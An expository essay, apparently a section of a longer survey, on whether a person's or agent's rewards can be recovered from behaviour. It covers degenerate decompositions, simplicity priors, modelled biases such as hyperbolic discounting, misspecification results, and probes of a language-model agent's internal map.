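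*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* replies that the choice matters less in physics. 

The essay compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes exactly the same predictions. No data will change their relative probability, but this does no harm, because a physicist can use either one. Two decompositions can also make the same predictions, but a helper who picks the wrong one may do the opposite of what the person wants.

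This answer is incomplete, because physicists also ask what would have happened if things had been different. If the only law is a list of actual events, publishing the launch codes for nuclear missiles would have changed nothing. The wrong division into laws and conditions can therefore also be dangerous.

History contains countless examples of the same laws acting on different conditions, but a person's behaviour shows her planner acting on only one reward function, hers. The observer can't give the mouse a new goal while keeping its planner the same, to see what changes. Adding food pellets of known worth, as in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, comes close to this, but the perverse mouse would hate the pellets and run to them anyway. An observer who already has the complete policy has no further experiments to run.

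### Unlimited induction on the complete policy

An optimist could reply that this observer doesn't need experiments, because she can consider every possible explanation. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction weights all programs that fit the data by their length. With unlimited computing power and a complete policy, an observer using it would find explanations at least as good as any people will ever find. If we require each explanation to include a utility function, we could then read off what the person wants.

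The reward function an observer infers may not describe what the agent wants. Suppose a mouse wants cheese but can't plan a route with more than three turns, and in longer mazes it always turns left. An observer who allows only Boltzmann-rational planners might find that a reward for cheese, with some noise, predicts four out of five moves and gives the mouse's moves the right probability on average. Describing each move then takes about 0.72 bits, or 722 bits for a thousand moves. A reward for following the mouse's actual rule predicts every move, so an observer looking for the shortest total description would choose it if the rule takes fewer than 722 extra bits to write down. A complete policy covers an unlimited number of moves, so the bits saved will eventually exceed the extra length of the rule.

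If the observer also allows planners that look only three turns ahead, then "it wants cheese" also fits perfectly. Both explanations predict every move, so more data will never favour either, and the observer can choose between them only by their length, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. The shortest explanation of a human being might not contain a recognisable planner and reward. It might simulate her neurons and fill in the reward with whatever adds least to the explanation's length.

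The approach looks more promising in a narrow domain. In an old video game, the score is a simple function of what appears on the screen. An observer who watches expert players could plausibly work out the score and use it to play better than they do. She would have to treat some of the experts' moves as mistakes, even though a more complicated reward would explain them. That means giving simplicity more weight than accuracy, which is reasonable only because she knows that games have simple scores.

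Sezener (2015), in *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design*, had already proposed a general framework for estimating a person's values from her behaviour with a simplicity prior. He argued that human values are too complex to write down by hand. If the prior covers planners and rewards together, the degenerate decompositions remain possible, and their probabilities relative to the true one depend only on length. If the conjecture is right and the true decomposition is a thousand bits longer than the degenerate ones, the framework assigns it almost no probability.

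If the conjecture is wrong, the framework still has to deal with the negated decomposition. Suppose only $R$ and $-R$ are left, and $R$ has probability $q$. The expected reward is then

$$qR + (1-q)(-R) = (2q-1)R.$$

At $q = 1/2$ this is zero everywhere, so a robot that maximises it has no reason to prefer any action over another. If the description with $R$ is one bit shorter, then $q = 2/3$ and the robot maximises $R/3$, which leads to the same choices as $R$. If it is one bit longer, then $q = 1/3$ and the robot maximises $-R/3$, so it does the worst it can for the person.

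### The choice of language and of measure

Where that bit falls depends on the programming language. Kolmogorov complexity differs between any two languages by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a contrived language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the true decomposition and everything else takes an extremely long program. There is no settled definition of a reasonable language.

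The choice of language matters much less when simplicity is used for prediction. Suppose the true theory takes 100 more bits to describe than a rival in some language. If the rival gives only even odds to outcomes that the true theory predicts with certainty, each such outcome favours the true theory by one bit, and 100 of them cancel the difference. But two decompositions of the same policy always make the same predictions, so no observation can offset a difference in their description lengths.

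Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem either. The planner for the mouse that wants only to do what it does checks every action against the policy, so with four actions it runs the policy four times. But one common measure adds only the logarithm of the running time, which makes the penalty two bits. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof for a measure that adds the running time itself. If planners can read the code of a reward function, they can recognise one built from a policy and run the policy just once. The planner for the mouse that wants nothing never looks at the reward, so it avoids the extra running time anyway.

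Limiting the complexity of only one part also fails, since each degenerate decomposition has either a trivial reward or a trivial planner. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three. But we could then describe the mouse as following a fixed rule upstairs and wanting only to do what it does downstairs, which divides the complexity between planner and reward. An observer can rule out any such description she thinks of, but similar ones will fit just as well. To exclude them all, she may have to specify the true decomposition herself.

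People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call *normative assumptions*, which go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. If their conjecture is wrong, simplicity might explain much of this agreement, but it still wouldn't explain why nobody who sees a friend enjoying dinner suspects that she hates the food and is trying to make herself miserable.

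## Which added assumptions make recovery possible, and what do errors in them cost?

Armstrong and Mindermann's *normative assumptions* are beliefs about which goals are likely and which choices are roughly rational, such as the belief that a friend enjoying dinner isn't trying to make herself miserable. The observer needs them because no observation can show whether the mouse that turns left in every lit corridor is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak assumptions and enough data will resolve the remaining ambiguity. They prefer weak assumptions because an observer with a wrong model can make disastrous decisions with great confidence.

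Researchers have tried assumptions of very different strengths, listed here roughly from the strongest to the weakest:

| What the observer assumes about the planner | What she can then infer |
|---|---|
| It follows one fixed rule, such as Boltzmann's | The reward, apart from the ambiguities that rule leaves |
| It has one of a few named biases, of unknown strength | The reward and the strength of the bias together |
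| It is the same in similar tasks, and she knows the reward in some of them | The planner, and then the rewards in the other tasks |
| It is the same in similar tasks and close to optimal | The planner and the rewards together |
| It is optimal in some situations and could be anything in others | The reward from the situations she trusts, and then the errors elsewhere |

### A fixed rule with noise

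Economists and machine learning researchers still commonly assume a fixed rule, as Rawat and Rust describe in their August 2026 survey. The usual rule is that the agent maximises reward with some noise, which excludes the perverse mouse before the observer has seen any data.

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of comes from Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues (2024) estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and the recommended routes improved by 16–24% on a measure of overall quality. Travel is a favourable case because, according to Christiano, people are close to rational when driving. Better routes also don't show that the parameters describe what travellers want, because many different reward functions lead to the same routes.

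### Naming the bias

An observer who knows that people have a particular bias can include it in her model and infer its strength along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann report that Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in 2015 for short-sighted planning and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward loses value quickly at first and more slowly as the delay grows. A common formula divides a reward $t$ steps away by $1 + kt$.

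*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) illustrates this kind of discounting with a choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. People typically choose the $110. Thirty days later, when the choice is between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, some of them take the $100. An ordinary discount factor can't explain the switch, because it reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each extra day of delay. The hyperbolic formula predicts the switch for anyone whose $k$ is above 0.1 per day.

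Suppose a woman leaves home for a café that is worth 6 to her. The short way takes seven minutes and passes a cake shop, worth 3, after four. A detour that avoids the shop takes eight minutes. With $k = 1$ per minute, her options look like this:

| Where she is | Cake shop | Café by the short way | Café by the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 3/5 = 0.60 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/9 ≈ 0.67 |
| At the shop door | 3/1 = 3 | 6/4 = 1.5 | |

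She takes the short way and ends up eating cake if she doesn't foresee her change of mind, and takes the detour if she does. An observer who thinks a few minutes' delay hardly matters would conclude from the first walk that she prefers the cake shop, and from the second that she dislikes the short street. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting can explain both walks by the same preference for the café. Shah and colleagues simulated both types of walker and found that one gave in to a small reward near its path, while the other took a longer, more dangerous route.

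The woman's choices can support the hyperbolic formula, but they don't show that the numbers 3 and 6 represent what she really wants. At the shop door she wants cake, and somebody could argue that the plan she made at home was the mistake. A helper who steers her to the café is making the normative assumption that her plan reflects what she really wants.

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who blames hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

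### Learning the planner from examples

Shah and colleagues tested whether a computer could learn a person's biases instead of guessing them. They assumed that the person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This assumption alone doesn't rule out a planner that minimises the negated reward, so they tried two ways to exclude it. The first method learned the planner from tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer rewards in new tasks. The second used no known rewards. It started with a planner trained to imitate a perfect agent, then adjusted the planner and rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

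The people in this experiment were twelve simulated agents moving around small grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. One was a perfect planner, and five had biases: two kinds of hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, overconfidence and underconfidence about where a move would lead. The other six were noisy versions of these. Each method saw an agent's policies in 8,000 grids, including 7,000 with known rewards for the method that needed them. A neural network served as the planner. Shah and colleagues then planned perfectly with each inferred reward and measured how much true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum:

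| Method | Average over all agents | Perfect agent | Noisy, overconfident agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 67.0 | 87.3 | 7.0 |
| Network that assumes the Boltzmann rule | 79.7 | 73.9 | 84.1 |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.2 |
| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 86.3 |
| Planner learned without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
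| Exact calculation that assumes perfect planning | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

The version without the near-optimal start inferred rewards that revealed almost nothing about what the agents wanted, but it predicted their behaviour better. When the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 72% of the perfect agent's moves, against 64% for the version with the near-optimal start. Someone choosing between the two by their predictions would therefore have picked the one with the worse inferred rewards.

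Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. This is true for the six agents without noise, where the exact calculation always beat both learned planners. But the exact calculation did very badly with some of the noisy agents, and the learned planners did better over all twelve. The scoring also makes it easy to do well with biased agents, because a robot that has identified the best square can go there and stay. Shah and colleagues suggest this is one reason assuming perfect planning often worked.

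Both methods assume that the agent has the same biases in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks. An observer who claims to know a person's reward in 7,000 tasks has also already made many judgements about what that person wants.

### Trusting the agent only in some situations

An observer can also trust an agent's choices in some situations and make no assumption about the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann model the woman whom a robot might drug with a planner that is fully rational until somebody interferes with her and ignores her reward after that. The observer infers her reward from the choices she makes before any interference, and can then calculate how much reward she loses because of it.

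This could help with a mouse that can't plan a route of more than three turns. In the contests and gambles that Amin and Singh use to measure rewards, the mouse only chooses whether to stay in a room or leave it. So the experimenter needs to trust the mouse's choices only in those 30 or so mazes, where it has almost nothing to plan. She can then work out the best route in every other maze and count the mouse's departures from it as mistakes.

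She still has to choose the situations in which she trusts the mouse's behaviour to show what it wants, and this choice can change what she infers. If she trusts the mouse in lit corridors, she takes its left turns there as a preference for turning left in the light; otherwise, she treats them as errors. She also has to assume that the mouse wants the same things in the situations she trusts and those she doesn't.

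### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

An agent with a known bias can reveal more about its goal than a perfect planner. Chan, Critch and Dragan give an example in *Human irrationality* (2021) with two rewards near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, so her direction shows which reward is larger.

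Suppose the rewards are worth 4 and 1, a fall is worth $-10$, and the chance of falling on the way to either reward is 0.5. Going for the larger reward has an expected value of $0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 10 = -3$, so a rational person stays away. An optimist who thinks the chance of falling is 0.1 expects $0.9 \times 4 - 0.1 \times 10 = 2.6$ from going for the larger reward and $-0.1$ from going for the smaller.

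Behaviour reveals something about a reward only where different rewards would lead to different behaviour, which is also why a Boltzmann-rational mouse's error rates are informative. But an observer who can build any environment has less need of the optimist, because she can fill in the hole that deters the rational person, who will then go for the larger reward too. To learn from the optimist's behaviour, she also has to know about the bias. Chan and colleagues find that an observer who mistakes a systematic bias for random noise is much worse at inferring the reward than one who models the bias correctly.

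### What a wrong model does

In 2017 two AI researchers, Steinhardt and Evans, collected cases in which a wrong model of a person leads to a wrong conclusion about her values:

- She walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that she knew this will infer that she wanted a walk.
- She takes a drug that is widely known to be useless. She may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects.
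- She keeps forgetting her password. Models of planning rarely include forgetting, so the observer may infer that she intends to keep resetting it.
- A pilot hits back by reflex when somebody attacks him. Software that records this as an action has already taken a position on whether reflexes express values.
- She spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. The theory that she enjoys boring tasks is right about 99% of her days. The theory that she wants the goal can be right about all of them, but a few errors in its details are enough to make it score worse.

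An observer with the complete policy can settle some of these cases by checking whether the woman still goes out when a message tells her that the café is closed, and whether she drops the boring task when somebody cancels the goal. But if the observer's model cannot represent how the person decides, seeing more behaviour may only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

Steinhardt and Evans show this with Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last. Suppose the work costs her 1, the paper is worth 30 and the reward comes ten days after she does the work. With hyperbolic discounting at $k = 1$ per day, working today is worth

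$$-1 + \frac{30}{11} \approx 1.73,$$

while working tomorrow looks better:

$$-\frac{1}{2} + \frac{30}{12} = 2.$$

So she puts it off, and the next day she does the same calculation. On the last day she writes the paper, because otherwise she would get nothing. An agent with an ordinary discount factor would write it on the first day or not at all, because if the work is worth doing, waiting only delays the benefit.

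Steinhardt and Evans applied two models to Alice's choices. One assumed that she planned perfectly apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, this model assigned a very high probability to her valuing the paper less than the effort of writing it. When she finished on the last day, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed her whole history to noise. The other model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

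### Which wrong planners still give a usable reward

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors an observer can make about an agent's planner and still infer a good enough reward. The observer finds a reward that would explain the agent's policy if the agent used the planner she assumes, when it actually uses a different one. They ask whether this reward has the same best policies as the true reward, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order, which matters if a robot trained on it doesn't reach a best policy.

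| Planner the observer assumes | Agents for which she gets the best policies right | Agents for which she gets the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only optimal ones | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any that take every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Boltzmann-rational ones, with any $\beta$ |
| Boltzmann variant with a bonus for spreading out choices | No simple description | Agents of the same kind, with any weight on the bonus |

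An observer who assumes perfect planning treats every choice as the best available, so the reward she infers is wrong wherever the agent errs. If she assumes the Boltzmann rule, she infers only that the most frequent action is the best. This is correct for any agent that chooses the best action more often than any other, whatever pattern its mistakes follow.

But the pattern does affect the rest of the ranking. Suppose a mouse likes cheese best, then water, then the lamp. It goes to the cheese 60% of the time, to the water 10% and to the lamp 30%, because it often confuses the doors to the water and the lamp. The observer correctly infers that cheese is best but puts the lamp above the water. If a robot uses her ranking and can't reach the cheese, it will take the mouse to the lamp.

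The tolerance for mistakes also doesn't cover most of the biases that psychologists study. A systematic bias can make the wrong action the most frequent one, as with Alice on each of her first eight days, and the guarantee fails if this happens in even one state.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate prove this for any model in which potential shaping or redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged, which includes nearly every model in use. In 2022 they had expected that a slightly wrong discount factor would give a slightly wrong reward, but left the question open.

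### A small error that reverses a preference

Suppose a mouse can enter a room and stay there forever, or remain outside, where nothing happens. It gets a treat as it enters. From the next step onwards, a cold floor costs it 10.5 per step and music plays. The experimenter knows what the treat and the floor are worth to the mouse, and she wants to know whether it likes the music. She changes the size of the treat until the mouse is indifferent about entering, which happens when the treat is worth 100. If the music is worth $w$ per step, then

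$$100 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(w - 10.5) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = 10.5 - 100\,\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.90$ this gives $w \approx -0.61$, and with $\gamma = 0.91$ it gives $w \approx +0.61$. If the true discount factor is 0.90 and the experimenter assumes 0.91, she will conclude that the mouse likes music it dislikes, and a helper who trusts her will play that music in the nest.

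Her error is only about 1% of the treat's value, but it reverses the sign of her estimate because the treat and the cold floor are both large and nearly cancel. A slight change in how they are weighed shifts the total by more than the quantity she wants to measure. She could have avoided the problem by letting the mouse choose between an endless stay with music and an endless stay without it, since its patience doesn't affect that choice.

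Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that no general guarantee can exclude such cases. Their measure of the distance between two rewards runs from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Most unrelated rewards are at a distance close to 0.5. Before measuring the distance, they remove the parts of each reward that don't affect the ranking and scale both rewards to the same overall size.

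If the assumed and true discount factors differ at all, there is provably no bound below 0.5 on the error that holds for every reward function. This result applies to any environment where the agent's actions make a difference. The same is true of any mistake about the dynamics, however small. An observer might avoid these results by ruling out rewards with large terms that nearly cancel, but she would need to be sure that the agent's true reward isn't one of them.

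Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed behaviour. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational mouse chooses cheese 50.1% of the time and water 49.9%, and the observer swaps the two figures. An error of 0.2 percentage points then reverses the inferred preference. They prove that every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward has this weakness, because two opposite rewards can lead to almost the same behaviour.

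### A more favourable bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they too begin with a negative result. For any finite set of recorded choices from a continuous range, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes, but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. This person departs from the observer's assumptions only at the exact actions in the record. For example, a driver might have to be unusually likely to turn the wheel by 10.00 degrees but not by 10.01. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely to exist.

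They then prove a bound for better-behaved planners. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters of the reward and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big).$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the assumed planner $\tilde\pi$ is from the real one $\pi^*$ when both have the true reward. The number $c$ comes from a condition on both planners called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as a reward grows, it must not become more likely again as the reward grows further. For example, somebody who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails, but they find that many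 natural biases satisfy it.

We can check the bound on a mouse whose only unknown is its gap, the amount by which it values cheese above water. Under the observer's model, a mouse with a gap of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ chooses cheese 75% of the time. The real mouse has this gap but chooses cheese 80% of the time, so she infers a gap of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, an error of 0.29. If she knows the gap is between $-\log 4$ and $\log 4$, then $c = 0.16$ for her model. If the real planner also meets the condition with this $c$, the bound on the error is about 0.30.

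The bound is weakest for the most reliable agents, because their choices are the most one-sided. If the gap could be large enough for the model to predict cheese 99% of the time, $c$ would fall to about 0.01, and the same five-point discrepancy could mean an error of 1.2. Hong and colleagues ran experiments with simulated biases in grids and in a lunar-landing game, and with demonstrations from real people, and found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

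Skalse and Abate object that the bound assumes a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and that the distance between parameters is a poor measure of error. For the mouse that chooses cheese 50.1% of the time, with $\beta = 1$, the observer infers a gap of $-0.004$ when the true gap is $0.004$. This error is tiny by Hong and colleagues' measure but the largest possible by Skalse and Abate's.

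The more sensible measure depends on whether the observer knows how reliably the mouse chooses. If she knows that it chooses fairly reliably, a nearly even split means that the mouse hardly cares which it gets, and it loses little if a robot brings it water. If she doesn't know how reliable it is, she can't rule out that the mouse wants the cheese very much but is bad at getting it. In that case, if a robot always brought it water, the mouse would lose all the cheese it was finding on its own.

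## Would unlimited simulation or a look inside the agent settle the matter?

An observer who can't tell whether a mouse is nearly indifferent or unreliable might hope that better access would help. Suppose she gets a perfect simulation of the mouse, which she can run as often as she likes, and then the program behind it.

### What a simulation adds to watching

A real mouse changes between trials because it learns, eats and gets tired, but the observer can reset a simulated mouse to exactly the same state and repeat the trial. Ten million repeats are enough to distinguish a mouse that chooses cheese 50.1% of the time from one that chooses it 49.9% of the time. The observer can also put the simulated mouse in situations that would never occur, such as a maze the size of a city.

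She can also choose what the mouse remembers. A real mouse can't learn the odds in Amin and Singh's gambles, but a simulated one can start with memories of a thousand trips through the trapdoor, about 300 of which led to the cheese.

In a simulation, the observer controls the weather. A simulated ice-cream seller can live for a year in a town where a coin toss decides the weather every morning. The observer can offer her the lotteries on rain that nobody could offer the real seller. This works only if she expects the coin to decide tomorrow's weather too, and the observer can't confirm that from her bets alone.

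The complete policy already contains everything the observer learns in these ways. A planted memory gives the agent another possible history, and the policy specifies what the agent does after each one. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an observer who knows the policy and the environment learns nothing by watching further. Simulations of the ordinary mouse and its perverse double, which has the opposite reward function and minimises it, would behave identically.

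Editing the simulated mouse is different because it changes the mouse's policy. Changing only its patience would distinguish the settler from the arriver, and changing only its goal would show what its planner does with other rewards. But the observer would first have to find the part of the program that holds the patience or the goal, and the mouse's behaviour doesn't show her where that is.

### The size of the table

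Suppose the mouse sees which of four rooms it is in and then picks one of three doors. There are four possible first observations, and each further step multiplies the number of histories by 12, because the mouse has three choices and might then see any of the four rooms. In a maze the mouse knows, each door may have only one possible room behind it, but the table covers every maze. So there are $4 \times 12^{t-1}$ histories that end at observation $t$.

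| Observations so far | Histories of that length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 48 |
| 3 | 576 |
| 10 | about $2 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 20 | about $1.3 \times 10^{21}$ |
| 75 | about $3 \times 10^{80}$ |

The last figure is larger than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The first three rows alone contain 628 entries, and there are about $4 \times 10^{299}$ ways to fill them with one door each.

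If the mouse is a perfect planner that knows its maze, the observer needs very few of these entries. Amin and Singh's procedure takes two environments to find the best of four rooms, two to find the worst, and ten to estimate the rewards of the other two to within about a thousandth. With at most four choices in each of these 14 environments, the observer needs at most 56 choices in all. This is enough because all the mouse's choices follow from four rewards once the maze and the discount factor are known. If the mouse could have any planner, the observer could not infer any entry from the others, and the mouse might do something new in an environment she skipped.

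### Determined, but not computable

Suppose the observer has the mouse's program instead of the table. The program determines every entry, but there are some questions about the whole table that no general method can answer. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

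For example, take any computer program $M$ and a robotic mouse that runs $M$ for $n$ steps before its $n$th move. The mouse then goes to the lamp room if $M$ has finished by then and stays away otherwise. It always moves on time, and it will eventually visit the lamp if and only if $M$ eventually finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it finishes. So no algorithm can determine, for every mouse of this kind, whether it will ever visit the lamp.

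If a rule assigns goals based on behaviour and gives different goals to a mouse that never visits the lamp and a mouse that eventually does, no algorithm can apply it to every program. Each case still has a right answer, because $M$ either finishes or doesn't. The same is true of simplicity as Armstrong and Mindermann measure it. Every computable policy has a shortest program, but no algorithm can find the length of that program for every policy.

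Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs. The observer may still be able to prove what one particular mouse will do. If she cares only about its first hundred moves, she can in principle compute them all. Even unlimited computing power doesn't help with the perverse mouse, because its behaviour fits two answers.

### Reading Alice's program

Even if behaviour fits two goals, the mechanism that produces it might fit only one. Armstrong and Mindermann work through an example in which Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, so she has a full house. Of the 990 hands Bob could hold, only the other two tens beat hers. But Bob has been playing as if he had very strong cards. Alice can call, in which case the better hand wins the money, or fold and let Bob have it.

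Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging by the odds. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win big, and be judging by his manner that he has the tens. In this hand, one goal is the exact negative of the other. Here are the two programs she might be running:

| | Program for money | Program for love |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates her chance of winning from | The cards | Bob's behaviour |
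| Result in this hand | High | Low |
| Calls if the chance is | Above 50% | Below 50% |
| Decision | Call | Call |

Anyone who can read Alice's program can see whether she is playing for money or for love. The complete policy would also distinguish the two programs, because they play other hands differently. If Bob played timidly, Alice would still call under the money program but fold under the love program. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that in practice we could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, though interpreting what we saw would again require normative assumptions.

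Two programs can make the same choice in every situation even though their code seems to describe different preferences. Suppose one program computes a number called "gain" for each option and chooses the option with the highest number. The other computes the same number with a minus sign, labels it "pleasure" and chooses the lowest. The second program seems to describe somebody who always does what she will enjoy least. But the programs differ only in a sign and a name, and the name doesn't affect the decisions. If a programmer replaced "pleasure" with "cost", the second program would make all the same decisions but would now describe somebody sensible.

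A look inside therefore helps only if the observer knows what the variables stand for. Philosophers call this the *symbol grounding* problem, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that for humans, this means grounding whatever serves as a symbol in the brain, where nothing has a label. With beliefs, the observer has some evidence. If a quantity rises whenever Alice's cards improve and doesn't change with what Bob does, it is reasonable to read it as an estimate based on her cards.

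A goal is harder to ground because there is no fact about the cards for it to match. The observer may find a quantity that the brain's planning maximises, but to call it a reward, she has to assume that agents want what their planning steers towards. This assumption is still normative, but it seems mild, because it doesn't specify how well the agent plans and it allows for any number of errors in turning the plan into movement.

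With that assumption, the observer can answer some questions that behaviour leaves open. A mouse with a fixed rule and a mouse that plans may make the same moves, but only the planner compares routes before it sets off. If the planner turns left in lit corridors because a reflex bypasses this comparison, the observer has some reason to call the turn a bias. She has some reason to call it a preference if the comparison gives extra weight to left turns in the light.

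### Can two agents with the same policy want different things?

Suppose a mouse wants cheese and also wants to be in its nest, but because of an injury, the second desire no longer affects anything the mouse does. An otherwise identical mouse never cared about the nest. The two mice have the same complete policy. If they were people, they would give the same answers to every question about nests, because answering is an action.

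Someone who thinks a desire is an inner state that normally causes behaviour will say that the mice want different things. A lookup table that reproduced all of a person's responses would have the same policy as her, but few people would say it had her desires. Economists who equate preference with choice, however, will say that the mice want the same thing. Dennett's view supports the same conclusion, because attributing a desire for the nest doesn't make predictions about the first mouse more accurate or descriptions of its behaviour shorter.

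But a test could distinguish the two mice. If a surgeon repaired the connection, the first mouse would head for the nest and the second would not. Neither mouse's table includes this, because the table describes only the mouse as it is before surgery. The difference seems to favour the first answer, though not decisively, since the operation might create a desire instead of releasing one that was already there. To tell which has happened, the observer needs a theory of what desires consist of. So does a helper deciding whether it would be kind to carry the injured mouse to its nest.

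### Probing a language model

Experimenters can reset a language-model agent, give it any history and inspect its internals. Arghal and colleagues did all of this with GPT-OSS-20B, the model that kept picking up useless keys. They doubt that the assumptions behind Amin and Singh's result hold for agents built on language models, so they combined behavioural tests with measurements of the model's internal state.

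In the main behavioural test, the model could see the whole grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open floors to dense mazes. The model tried ten grids for each combination of size and density, ten times each. It made more wrong moves in larger and denser grids. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not showing a bias towards a particular direction or corner.

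Arghal and colleagues then recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers, just before it began to reason about a move. They trained a small neural network, called a *probe*, to predict from these numbers what was in each square. It was right about 70% of the time, and its best result was 75.7% on 11×11 grids. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, was right 39.1% of the time on those grids. The better probe placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it often failed to detect walls.

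The observer can use the map decoded by the probe to distinguish a mistaken belief from a missing goal. If the model makes a wrong move, she can check whether the move would have been right had that map been accurate.

| Grid size | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
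| 9×9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11×11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13×13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

Averaged over all conditions, 57.9% of the wrong moves made sense on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of this agreement must be chance, because there are only four possible moves and an inaccurate map will often make a wrong move look right. The real grid accounts for the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map does at every size. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced a blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded maps did better than the real grid, but more candidates also give each move more ways to count as correct.

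Another probe was used to test whether the model's activations encoded plans. It predicted the next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't build a plan of its own from its earlier predictions. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time with activations recorded after the model had reasoned, against 25% for guessing. With activations recorded before the reasoning, it got only 41.5% of first moves right but did better on longer sequences, predicting the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, against about 0.1% for guessing. The map also became harder to decode after the reasoning, so the model may have been replacing a general picture of the grid with its next step.

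None of this shows that the model uses what the probes found. To test whether it does, Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with ones from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the points where they had read the map had no effect on the model's moves. The moves were affected only when they changed all the layers at once, either at the description of the grid or just before the model gave its move.

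The probes also give more evidence about the model's beliefs than about its goals. They can locate the goal square because the model represents the square's position, but a model trying to avoid the square would have to represent its position too. In this study, the goal came from the instructions, and the probes helped explain why the model sometimes failed to reach it.

### Letting the person think it over

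The observer could let a simulation of the person work out her goal instead of searching her brain for it. This is a form of *indirect normativity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying values by a procedure for finding them instead of by a list. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) gave what he believed was the first precise goal of this kind that would not obviously lead to terrible results, though he did not consider it an adequate solution.

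The observer makes a mathematical model of a person's brain, then specifies a virtual environment in which that person can reflect for a very long time with unlimited computing power. The utility function is whatever the person finally settles on. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to defining $n$ as the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is an exact definition of a number that is very hard to compute. A machine with this goal could reason about the likely result without running the whole simulation, as people do when they guess that nobody would favour torture after centuries of reflection.

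A critic in the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a post about Christiano's proposal, shows that such reasoning can fail. Suppose the definition replaces the brain data with a scrambled code and an instruction to search for the data that produce it. The definition still gives the same utility function, since only one set of data produces the code. But a machine that can't break the code could learn nothing from the definition about whether torture is bad.

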